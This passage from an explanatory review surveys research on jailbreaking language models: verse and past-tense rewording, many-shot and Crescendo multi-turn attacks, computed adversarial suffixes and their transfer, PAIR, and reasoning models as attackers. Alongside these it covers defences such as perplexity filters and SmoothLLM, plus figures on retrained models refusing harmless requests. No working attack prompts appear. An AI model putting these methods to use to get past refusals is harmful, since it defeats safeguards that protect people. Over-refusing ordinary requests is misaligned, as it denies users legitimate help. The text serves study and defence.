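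The converted requests are the stronger evidence because they have a prose baseline. The study gives no such baseline for the 20 hand-written poems, so the 62% does not show how much the verse added. The two sets also contain different requests, and the 19-point gap between them may reflect that difference as much as the quality of the poems. The gap was especially wide on some models that resisted the converted verse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave unsafe answers to 45% of the hand-written poems and 10% of the converted ones. With only 20 poems, however, a single answer moves a model's score by five points.

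The differences between developers suggest that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in verse. Anthropic's average rose by three points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers in verse than in prose. OpenAI's models averaged 26% on the hand-written poems, but its three GPT-5 models scored between 0% and 10%, while its two open models scored 50% and 65%. The study does not establish whether these differences come from safety training or from other safeguards around the models.

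Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that smaller models resist verse better, perhaps because they cannot work out the metaphors. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern, with attack success rates on the converted verse of 1.5% for the smallest model, 3.7% for the middle one and 6.1% for the largest. Other families do not fit it. Three Gemini models of different sizes scored within two points of each other, and the smaller of the two Qwen models resisted less well than the larger.

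### Judges and critics

Three open models judged every answer, and a majority vote decided whether it was unsafe. Five people also labelled 600 of the answers, and the researchers report that these labels agreed strongly with the models' judgements. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, so each helped to grade its own answers. An answer could count as unsafe for engaging willingly with a harmful request, even if it contained nothing useful.

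The researchers think their figures are probably too low because they judged cautiously, but they also cite evidence that model judges tend to count too many answers as harmful, which would make the figures too high. The same judges graded the answers to prose and verse, so a general tendency to overcount cannot explain the jump from 8% for prose to 43% for verse. Some of the jump could come from the judges making this error more often on answers to poems.

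Converting a request into verse can also change what it asks for. The researchers checked that each poem stayed in its original category of harm, and discarded fewer than 1%. A poem can pass that check and still be vaguer than the original request or ask for something slightly different.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The abstract reports success rates up to 18 times those for prose, while the introduction says up to three times. The average rate rose about fivefold, and the figure of 18 is close to the largest increase for any one model, from 2.9% to 55.4% on Qwen3 Max. The text also says attack success rates on the Claude models ranged from 45% to 55% for the hand-written poems, but the listed results are 10%, 35% and 45%.

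The team withheld the poems for safety reasons, which makes the 62% figure hard for others to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with that decision in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, writing, "They should release their data." A reader's comment under the post cites a harsher critic, David Gerard, who considers such papers marketing. Seven of the ten authors list an affiliation with DEXAI, which evaluates AI safety and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe. That interest makes independent replication more important, though it does not make the results wrong.

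The study argues that regulators should not rely on benchmarks that test each request in only one wording, because a change of style can greatly reduce refusals. MLex asked the European Commission and several of the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for comment, but none responded immediately.

### Why refusal fails when understanding does not

DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (December 2025) reported that it was "not entirely clear why" verse worked. The Icaro Lab researchers looked for the cause in a single open model, Qwen3-14B. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) reports that verse raised the jailbreak success rate on that model from 10% to 47%.

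In an experiment on Qwen3-14B, researchers altered one poetic feature at a time in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. When they removed the rhyme, the model refused five of the 30 poems that had previously succeeded. Adding rhyme to prose that the model had refused produced seven unsafe answers, but in all seven the rhyme had displaced words that usually lead to a refusal. No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for an unsafe answer. Apparently the model had learned to refuse partly by vocabulary, which verse tends to change. Length may matter too, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose.

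Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined Qwen3-14B's attention weights, which determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones. They could use these weights to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but could predict much less accurately whether the model would give an unsafe answer. The model evidently detected the poetic form, but this did not help it refuse.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked inside models for a similar gap between languages. In several cases, a model's internal signals still separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, yet the model seldom refused the harmful ones. The signals were weaker in languages with less training data, perhaps too weak to trigger a refusal. The models often still answered harmless requests in those languages, so a general loss of understanding cannot explain the missing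 refusals. Mismatched generalisation requires only that models keep the meaning of a request, but these models also kept some internal sign that it was harmful.

### Training on the missing forms

The obvious remedy is to add the missing form to safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on 50 other harmful requests, making 20 attempts at each, and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

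| Share of refusals in the retraining data | Success rate of past-tense requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests the model had not seen in training, but when it removed the weakness almost completely, the model also refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mixture was a better compromise. It left the model about as resistant as Llama 3 8B, which complied with 27% of the past-tense requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones. The researchers expect that more training data would improve the balance. But their test covers a form the developer already knows about, while the poetry researchers were looking for one that developers had missed.

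More recent work on languages suggests that needless refusals are avoidable. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used templates to extend safety training to many languages, and needless refusals fell even in languages that the training had left out. In Armenian, one of the omitted languages, the open model Apertus went from refusing 16.7% of the paper's harmless test requests to none. A Llama model's refusal rate in Basque, also omitted, fell from 22% to 4.9%.

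Refusal training can also make a model's answers less correct. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. In low-resource languages, the original Llama 8B averaged 2.67, and a version given refusal training on a balanced mix of languages averaged 1.71. For the larger Llama 70B, the averages were 4.01 and 3.31.

### Tests on newer models

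The language gap has narrowed on some models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human labels, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, although protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026) tested prompts with parts in Spanish or Chinese. GPT-5.4 mini refused at least 97% of the requests in all nine arrangements, while a Mistral model's refusals depended more on which part was in which language. Both languages have plenty of training text, so this result is weak evidence about rarer ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* measured average success rates ranging from 1% to 37% in low-resource languages on seven open models.

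Changes of style remained a bigger problem in 2026 tests. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) put harmful requests into short stories and reported an average success rate of 71% on 26 models, 25 of which were also in the poetry study. Anthropic's models were again among the most resistant, but their resistance to poems evidently did not carry over fully to stories. The success rate against them was 48%, compared with 30% for the hand-written poems.

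Some benchmarks now test each request in several forms. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses five wordings for each of 370 harmful requests, on the grounds that one wording can make a model look safer than it is. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tests 31 models on requests rewritten in several literary and scholarly styles. The original requests succeeded 4% of the time, and the rewritten ones between 37% and 65%, depending on the style. This benchmark also comes from Icaro Lab, so the evidence for the largest effects of style still comes mainly from one group.

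## Long conversations and many examples

Most of the jailbreaks described so far fit into one short message. But a model computes each token from all the text it has received, so whatever comes before a harmful request can affect the answer. Two studies from April 2024 exploited this. Anthropic filled a single long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Microsoft worked up to a harmful request gradually, through a conversation in which each message looked harmless.

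### Learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists ten English words with their French translations and then an eleventh English word alone, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning and each example a "shot". The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

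The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits the number of examples. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more by April 2024. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that many examples, unlike a few, can override biases from pretraining and work about as well as fine-tuning. This is useful for adapting a model without retraining it, but it also suggests that enough harmful examples might override a model's tendency to refuse.

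### The many-shot study

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts that contained up to 256 invented exchanges, followed by the real request. In each exchange, a fictitious assistant did something the target model would normally refuse. A model without safety training wrote the exchanges. The attack needed a developer's interface, because chat services such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history.

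On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. The researchers also gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful answers. This is good evidence that the examples changed the models' behaviour, but an attacker has no use for answers to a personality test. For the more dangerous requests, the researchers used a classifier to check whether the model had refused, which does not measure how useful its answers were.

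The examples did not have to match the final request. Claude 2.0 still refused to help with deception when all the examples concerned discrimination, but it complied when they covered several kinds of harm other than deception. The model had apparently learned a general pattern of compliance.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how probable a given harmful answer became as they added examples. Averaged over many requests, the results followed a power law:

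−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples. The left side is large when the answer is improbable and reaches zero when it is certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and K is the floor that the left side approaches as n grows.

Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, and the harmful answer is a single word. With one example, the left side is 8, so the probability is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. With four examples, the left side is 8/√4 = 4, and the probability is 1.8%. Each further fourfold increase halves the left side again. The table compares this invented model with two altered versions.

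| Examples | Original model (C = 8, α = 0.5) | C doubled to 16 | α cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

Doubling C makes the attack far less likely to work with a few examples, but an attacker can cancel the gain by supplying four times as many. Cutting α makes additional examples nearly useless. Raising K to 3 would also help, because the attack's chance of working could then never exceed 5%, however long the prompt.

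When K is zero, the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets the line's height, or intercept, and α its slope. Ordinary in-context learning followed the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as logic and general-knowledge questions. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning work in related ways, though two different processes can produce curves of the same shape. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and so needed fewer of them. (The Best-of-N experiments found a separate power law, for repeated attempts at a request.)

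### Why safety training left the slope unchanged

Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not flatten the slope, much like doubling C in the table. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. In tests with longer prompts, this training also raised the intercept but left the slope largely unchanged.

The training had made a harmful answer less likely at first, but the model still learned from bad examples at the same rate. If it learns from them through the same mechanism it uses to learn a translation task, removing that mechanism would damage a skill that users want. A higher intercept may be enough for a model with a short context window, because the attacker runs out of room for more examples. But the researchers found that adding another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

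A shorter context window would stop the attack, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Anthropic had more success changing the prompt before it reached the model. With 205 examples, requests involving deception succeeded 61% of the time. Examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this rate only to 54%, while written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The study did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use.

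*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) did flatten the slope, working with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. (Nina Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study.) A company that hosts a model can strip from a user's input the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so an attacker has to imitate them. The researchers included attacks with imitation markers in their training data, and they believe this is why their training worked when the earlier attempt had not.

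With the longest prompts, the original model gave acceptable answers only 3% to 4% of the time in a test that encouraged insults, and 54% to 79% of the time on three sets of harmful questions. After training, these rates rose to between 96% and 100%. The model still learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as before, so a model can resist bad examples without losing in-context learning. It also refused fewer innocent requests.

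It is less clear whether the result holds for much longer prompts, since the tests stopped at about 8,000 tokens. On one set of questions, adding examples still had some effect, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks might start to work again at about 256 examples. The judges preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations, apparently because training had changed the model's style.

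### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Microsoft's Crescendo attack. The user opens with a general question about a subject and then asks for small changes or additions to what the model has written. Crescendo gets the model to produce a real record of compliance, instead of supplying an invented one as many-shot jailbreaking does. In the Wharton experiments on commitment, a small agreement likewise made a larger one more likely.

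Microsoft researchers measured the effect of the earlier messages in a three-message conversation designed to make Llama 2 70B swear. After the first two messages, the model had a 99.9% probability of accepting the last request. Without the first message, the probability was 17.3%. When the last message named what the user wanted instead of referring back to the model's answer, the probability fell below 1%. These figures come from one mild request, and the researchers inferred acceptance from the first word of the reply.

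The researchers tried ten tasks by hand on seven models, with up to four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though an output filter caught two of the answers. Some tasks were serious, such as getting a recipe for an illegal drug, while others asked for a rant full of swearing or a story about a knife fight.

The researchers also automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the messages and judge the answers, and compared it with their own version of many-shot jailbreaking. They usually made ten attempts per request.

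| Target and requests | Crescendo, average attempt | Crescendo, at least one success | Many-shot, average attempt | Many-shot, at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 requests | 56% | 98% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini Pro, 50 requests | 83% | 100% | 35% | 88% |
| GPT-4, 100 other requests | 63% | 91% | 39% | 70% |

The comparison probably favours Crescendo. Microsoft did not have Anthropic's code or examples, and it used about 100 examples per prompt, well short of Anthropic's maximum. The Crescendo program could also withdraw several refused messages and try again within a single attempt. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft found no clear effect of model size. The smallest and largest Llama 2 models were about equally vulnerable to Crescendo.

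### Multi-turn tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers call a conversation with several user messages "multi-turn". Splitting an attack into several messages does not necessarily make it stronger. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both forms and found average success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations. Results differed greatly between models. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations, whereas every attack that worked on GPT-3.5 as a conversation also worked as a single prompt.

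Gradual escalation seems to matter more than the number of messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, not much less often than on the ordinary version, whereas unfamiliar single-message attacks in earlier tests had averaged only 3.8% against the hardened model. The two figures come from different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. *SafeDialBench* (2025) found that models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then dropped sharply, so a short test conversation can miss the problem.

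The network and security company Cisco has run two large surveys. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models and found multi-turn success rates between 26% and 93%. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Success rates ranged from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks and from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Against three of Amazon's Nova models, single prompts succeeded more than three times as often as multi-turn attacks. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on single-prompt scores could choose the wrong one.

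Such surveys do not show how much of the difference comes from the conversation itself. An attacker who sends several messages gets more tries and can learn from each refusal. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 requests while holding the number of turns, retries and other resources fixed. The ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also changed the measured success rates considerably.

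### Checking the whole conversation

A filter that reads one message at a time is poorly suited to detecting Crescendo, because each message can look innocent on its own. A user might ask about the history of a weapon, then ask the model to expand on its answer. The second message contains no suspicious words because the subject is in the model's earlier reply. Microsoft found that its existing filters could not detect the attack in individual messages. When it gave the same filters the whole conversation, with no other improvements, Crescendo became significantly less effective, though the company published no figures. Reminding GPT-4 of its principles with every message worked less well. It made the hardest tasks harder to jailbreak but had little effect on requests for political misinformation.

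In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. That seems too pessimistic given Microsoft's own result, unless they meant a defence that stops such attacks completely. As with role-play, output filters work regardless of how the user led up to the answer, but they are less effective against misinformation, which can look like an ordinary article.

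Newer detectors are designed for conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes one that processes each message separately and then looks for patterns across them, which takes less computation than rereading the full text. On unfamiliar kinds of data, it did better than a range of alternatives, including Claude Opus 4.7 used as a detector.

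More context can also make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) adapted a detector that looks for signs of an unsafe request in a model's internal calculations. It scored groups of consecutive user messages and used the highest group score as the conversation's score. When the harmless conversations in the test were artificial, a jailbreak scored higher than a harmless conversation 98% of the time. When they were realistic, scoring longer groups made the detector less accurate than scoring one message at a time.

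Long conversations also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent. If one flagged message is enough to block a conversation, the detector will block about 5% of harmless 50-message conversations. The study therefore recommends adjusting the threshold for conversation length and using realistic harmless examples to set it.

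## Character strings computed on open models

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could compute a short string of words and symbols, mostly nonsense, that made a model much less likely to refuse a harmful request when the string was added after it. The calculation needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's internal numbers, so the researchers ran it on open models. Some of the strings also worked on closed models such as GPT-4. Researchers call it transfer when an attack succeeds on a model other than the one it was made on.

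### Searching with gradients

A gradient shows how a result responds to small changes in each of the numbers it depends on. For example, if f = x² + 3y, then at x = 1, y = 2, raising x by 0.01 raises f by about 0.02, and raising y by 0.01 raises f by 0.03, so the gradient at that point is (2, 3). Developers train language models by using gradients to calculate how each weight affects the model's error, then shifting all the weights slightly to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how changes to the input would affect the output.

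Zou and colleagues wanted the reply to open by agreeing to the request and restating it. If r is the request, s the added string and a₁, a₂, … the tokens of that opening, the program looks for the s that minimises

L(s) = −[log P(a₁ | r, s) + log P(a₂ | r, s, a₁) + …]

This is the same as maximising the probability of the whole opening. If the opening has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the model will produce it about 0.1% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so 35% of the time. Wei and colleagues had found that a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The opening needs to restate the request because a string that merely changed the subject could also produce a cheerful opening, followed by something harmless.

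A token can only be swapped for another, not adjusted slightly like a pixel, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of a swap's effect. The program uses this estimate to shortlist replacement tokens, tries some of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. To find a string that works widely, it adds up L over many requests and several models.

### Success on open and closed models

The researchers used 25 harmful requests to compute one string for each of two open models, then tested each string on 100 other requests. The string for Vicuna 7B worked on 98% of them, and the string for Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 84%. A slightly different, older search method did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

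For the transfer tests, the researchers computed strings on versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on 388 requests. The table's last column counts a request as a success if any of four strings (three short and one longer) worked.

| Closed model | Plain request | Best short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
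| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

PaLM 2's figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any complied. The rates for all the models may also be too high. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) describes the original test for success as brittle phrase matching, and Souly and colleagues later found that this kind of judge overstates success.

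Claude 2's low rate does not prove that the model itself was robust. Its chat website seemed to filter out some requests before they reached the model, and Zou and colleagues still obtained some harmful content from Claude 2 after a person prepared the conversation. They shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

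### Why a string works on other models

Zou and colleagues offered two explanations for transfer. The first is distillation, or training one model on another's output. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so an attack that works on Vicuna may well work on ChatGPT. This would explain why GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was the easiest closed model to break. The second is that models trained on similar text come to process it in similar ways and so share weaknesses.

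Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the first explanation directly. In each of three pairs of open models, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless requests. The two models' internal representations of text became more alike, and jailbreaks made on the trained model, including computed strings, then worked better on the other. The training included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests, so the trained model had not simply copied the other's responses to jailbreaks.

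Angell and colleagues also ran 10,329 existing jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. When two models represented text very similarly, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. This fits the second explanation, although strength was also a good predictor for some dissimilar pairs. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit both the way models represent text and gaps in safety training.

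Other results show that transfer is much less reliable than the 2023 figures suggest. Meade and colleagues recomputed strings on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open models. The strings did not raise the average rate of harmful answers on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Strings made on Llama 2 7B failed even on Llama 2 13B, so transfer is not guaranteed even between closely related models. All the resistant models had received safety training based on ratings of their replies. Models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers looked safe when asked plainly but were easy to break with a string.

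Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports transfer rates of 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for GPT-4, far below the 86.6% and 46.9% originally reported. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two studies used different strings and OpenAI may have changed the models between them.

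In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what successful strings do inside a model. They computed 10,000 strings on each of four open models and measured each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Strings that pushed the activity further away from refusal were more likely to work on new requests. It made little difference how similar in meaning the new request was to the one the string was computed for.

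*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) identifies a likely cause of that push. Just before a model replies, it gathers information from the whole prompt at the last few token positions. In Gemma 2 2B, successful strings dominated those positions so heavily that the harmful request contributed almost nothing. When the researchers cut the connection between the string and those positions, the jailbreaks nearly always failed. The strings that worked on the most requests were also the most dominant. Weakening this effect at least halved the attack's success and did little harm to ordinary performance. The experiments used only small open models, so it is uncertain whether the same process explains the results on GPT-4.

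### Filtering improbable text

Most computed strings look like gibberish, which suggests an obvious defence. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text as a whole. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + …])

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

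Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the filter's threshold just high enough to let through every request in a set of plain harmful requests. The filter caught all the prompts that contained computed strings for four of five open models, and 99% of them for the fifth. A version that scored short stretches of text one at a time caught all the prompts for all five models.

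The basic filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the version that checked short stretches of text flagged 9%, or as many as 16% with one model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that computer code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a filter would be especially troublesome for programmers. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting one in ten harmless prompts was untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts for further checks.

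They also tried to defeat their own filter by making the search favour probable text. The search seldom found strings that were both probable and effective. Once most strings could pass the basic filter, they had lost much of their effect, and the best variant passed the stricter filter only 32% of the time.

This advantage lasted until October 2023, when *AutoDAN* presented a gradient method that produces readable text. Its additions had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal users' prompts was 126. A filter would have had to flag over 90% of normal prompts to bring the method's success rate below 60%. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the most effective attacks on Llama 2 7B tend to be less probable than real text, so filters still restrict attackers somewhat. But they cannot detect a harmful request written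 in ordinary prose.

### Changing the input at random

Computed strings are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing a tenth of a string's characters at random could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence, also called SmoothLLM, changes some characters in each of several copies of a prompt and gives the copies to the model. It then checks whether each reply is a jailbreak and returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

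Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With N copies, the defence works with probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over every t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the chance of stopping the attack from 80% to 99.4%. If α is only 0.3, ten copies lower it from 30% to 15%, because most of the votes now go the wrong way. SmoothLLM therefore depends on attacks that usually break when a few characters change.

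Computed strings met that condition. Without SmoothLLM, they succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% with enough copies, and to 14% and 3% with only two. Strings that Robey and colleagues computed against an approximation of the defended system did no better.

Readable jailbreaks, such as Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts, still work after a few typing errors much more often than computed strings do. Against prompts written by another model, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

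Using ten copies also takes ten times as many queries to the model, and the defence can make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. A variant in which the model answers the original prompt whenever the vote classifies it as safe avoided such losses on another test.

Robey and colleagues derived a mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM, but it assumes that a string always works until a certain number of its characters have changed, and then always fails. Real strings do not have such a sharp limit. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the assumption with a probability of failure based on measurements.

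### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 method does much worse on some newer models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it directly on three open models. As judged by GPT-4o, it succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. On GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded more often with requests for harmful computer code, at 12.3%.

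Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the models also differ in developer and training. They also used a shorter search than Zou and colleagues did, which may have weakened the attack most on the hardest model to jailbreak.

Transfer to leading closed models has become rare. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injections that try to make an AI agent take an unauthorised action, such as sending an email. They tested strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against other models. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jailbreak rates could differ from these prompt injection rates, but the sharp drop outside the Qwen family matches the earlier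 evidence that transfer depends on similarity between models.

Better search methods could raise these success rates. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes a gradient-free method that reached 90.2% on Llama 2, compared with 43.9% for the 2023 method. Its strings transferred to GPT-3.5 82.9% of the time but to GPT-4 at most 22% of the time. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones on open models. A low success rate for the 2023 method is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a newer one.

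Researchers had practical reasons to turn to readable attacks, which can pass perplexity filters and survive random changes. They need only black-box access, so an attacker can develop them on the target itself instead of relying on transfer. They can also take less time to produce. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write and revise readable injections, which took about 0.6 hours per attack, compared with 1.5 hours for a computed string. The readable injections succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, and the computed strings about 24%. In a separate test, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using gradients.

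GPT-5 also resisted most of the readable injections, which succeeded just under 5% of the time. But when the researchers made four attempts at each combination of user task and attack goal, at least one succeeded for 30% of the combinations.

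## One model attacking another: the 2026 study of reasoning models

Writing readable jailbreaks by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent personas, and Microsoft used it to hold Crescendo conversations. Using one model to look for weaknesses in another is called automated red teaming, and its early aim was to find faults before users did.

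### From writing questions to revising attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. A second copy of Gopher wrote half a million questions that people might use to start a conversation. A classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive. Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, so most of the offensive answers were faults that an ordinary user might run into, not jailbreaks.

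The researchers then trained the question-writer by rewarding it each time a question drew an offensive answer. The best version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Training had narrowed the questions to one successful pattern, which is a poor result for a developer, who needs to find many different faults, not thousands of examples of the same one.

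Perez's question-writer did not revise a question after seeing the answer. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, added that step. Their method, called PAIR, runs a loop:

1. The attacker writes a prompt intended to get a particular forbidden answer.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker sees the reply and the verdict, and writes a new prompt.

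Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the target has no record of the earlier attempts. With up to 90 prompts for each of 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests with the open model Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. In a sample that people had labelled, the judge missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly counted 7% of the failures as successes.

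A successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost about three cents, whereas the 2023 string method needed nearly two hours on specialised hardware. Because PAIR's prompts were ordinary prose, a perplexity filter cut their success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, compared with a drop from 56% to 3% for the computed strings.

It is less clear how much refusals helped the attacker improve its prompts. PAIR ran many lines of attack side by side, and most successes came on the first or second prompt in a line, so trying many different openings may have mattered more than revising them.

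### Four attackers, nine targets

In PAIR, the attacker had to fit everything into one message. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published by Thilo Hagendorff, Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver in Nature Communications in February 2026, let the attacker hold a whole conversation with the target. It also used reasoning models as attackers, and these could plan in written notes hidden from the target.

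The researchers gave each of four attackers a set of instructions and a forbidden goal, then left it to exchange ten rounds of messages with each of nine targets. They did this for 70 goals in seven domains: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poisons, and weapons and explosives, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

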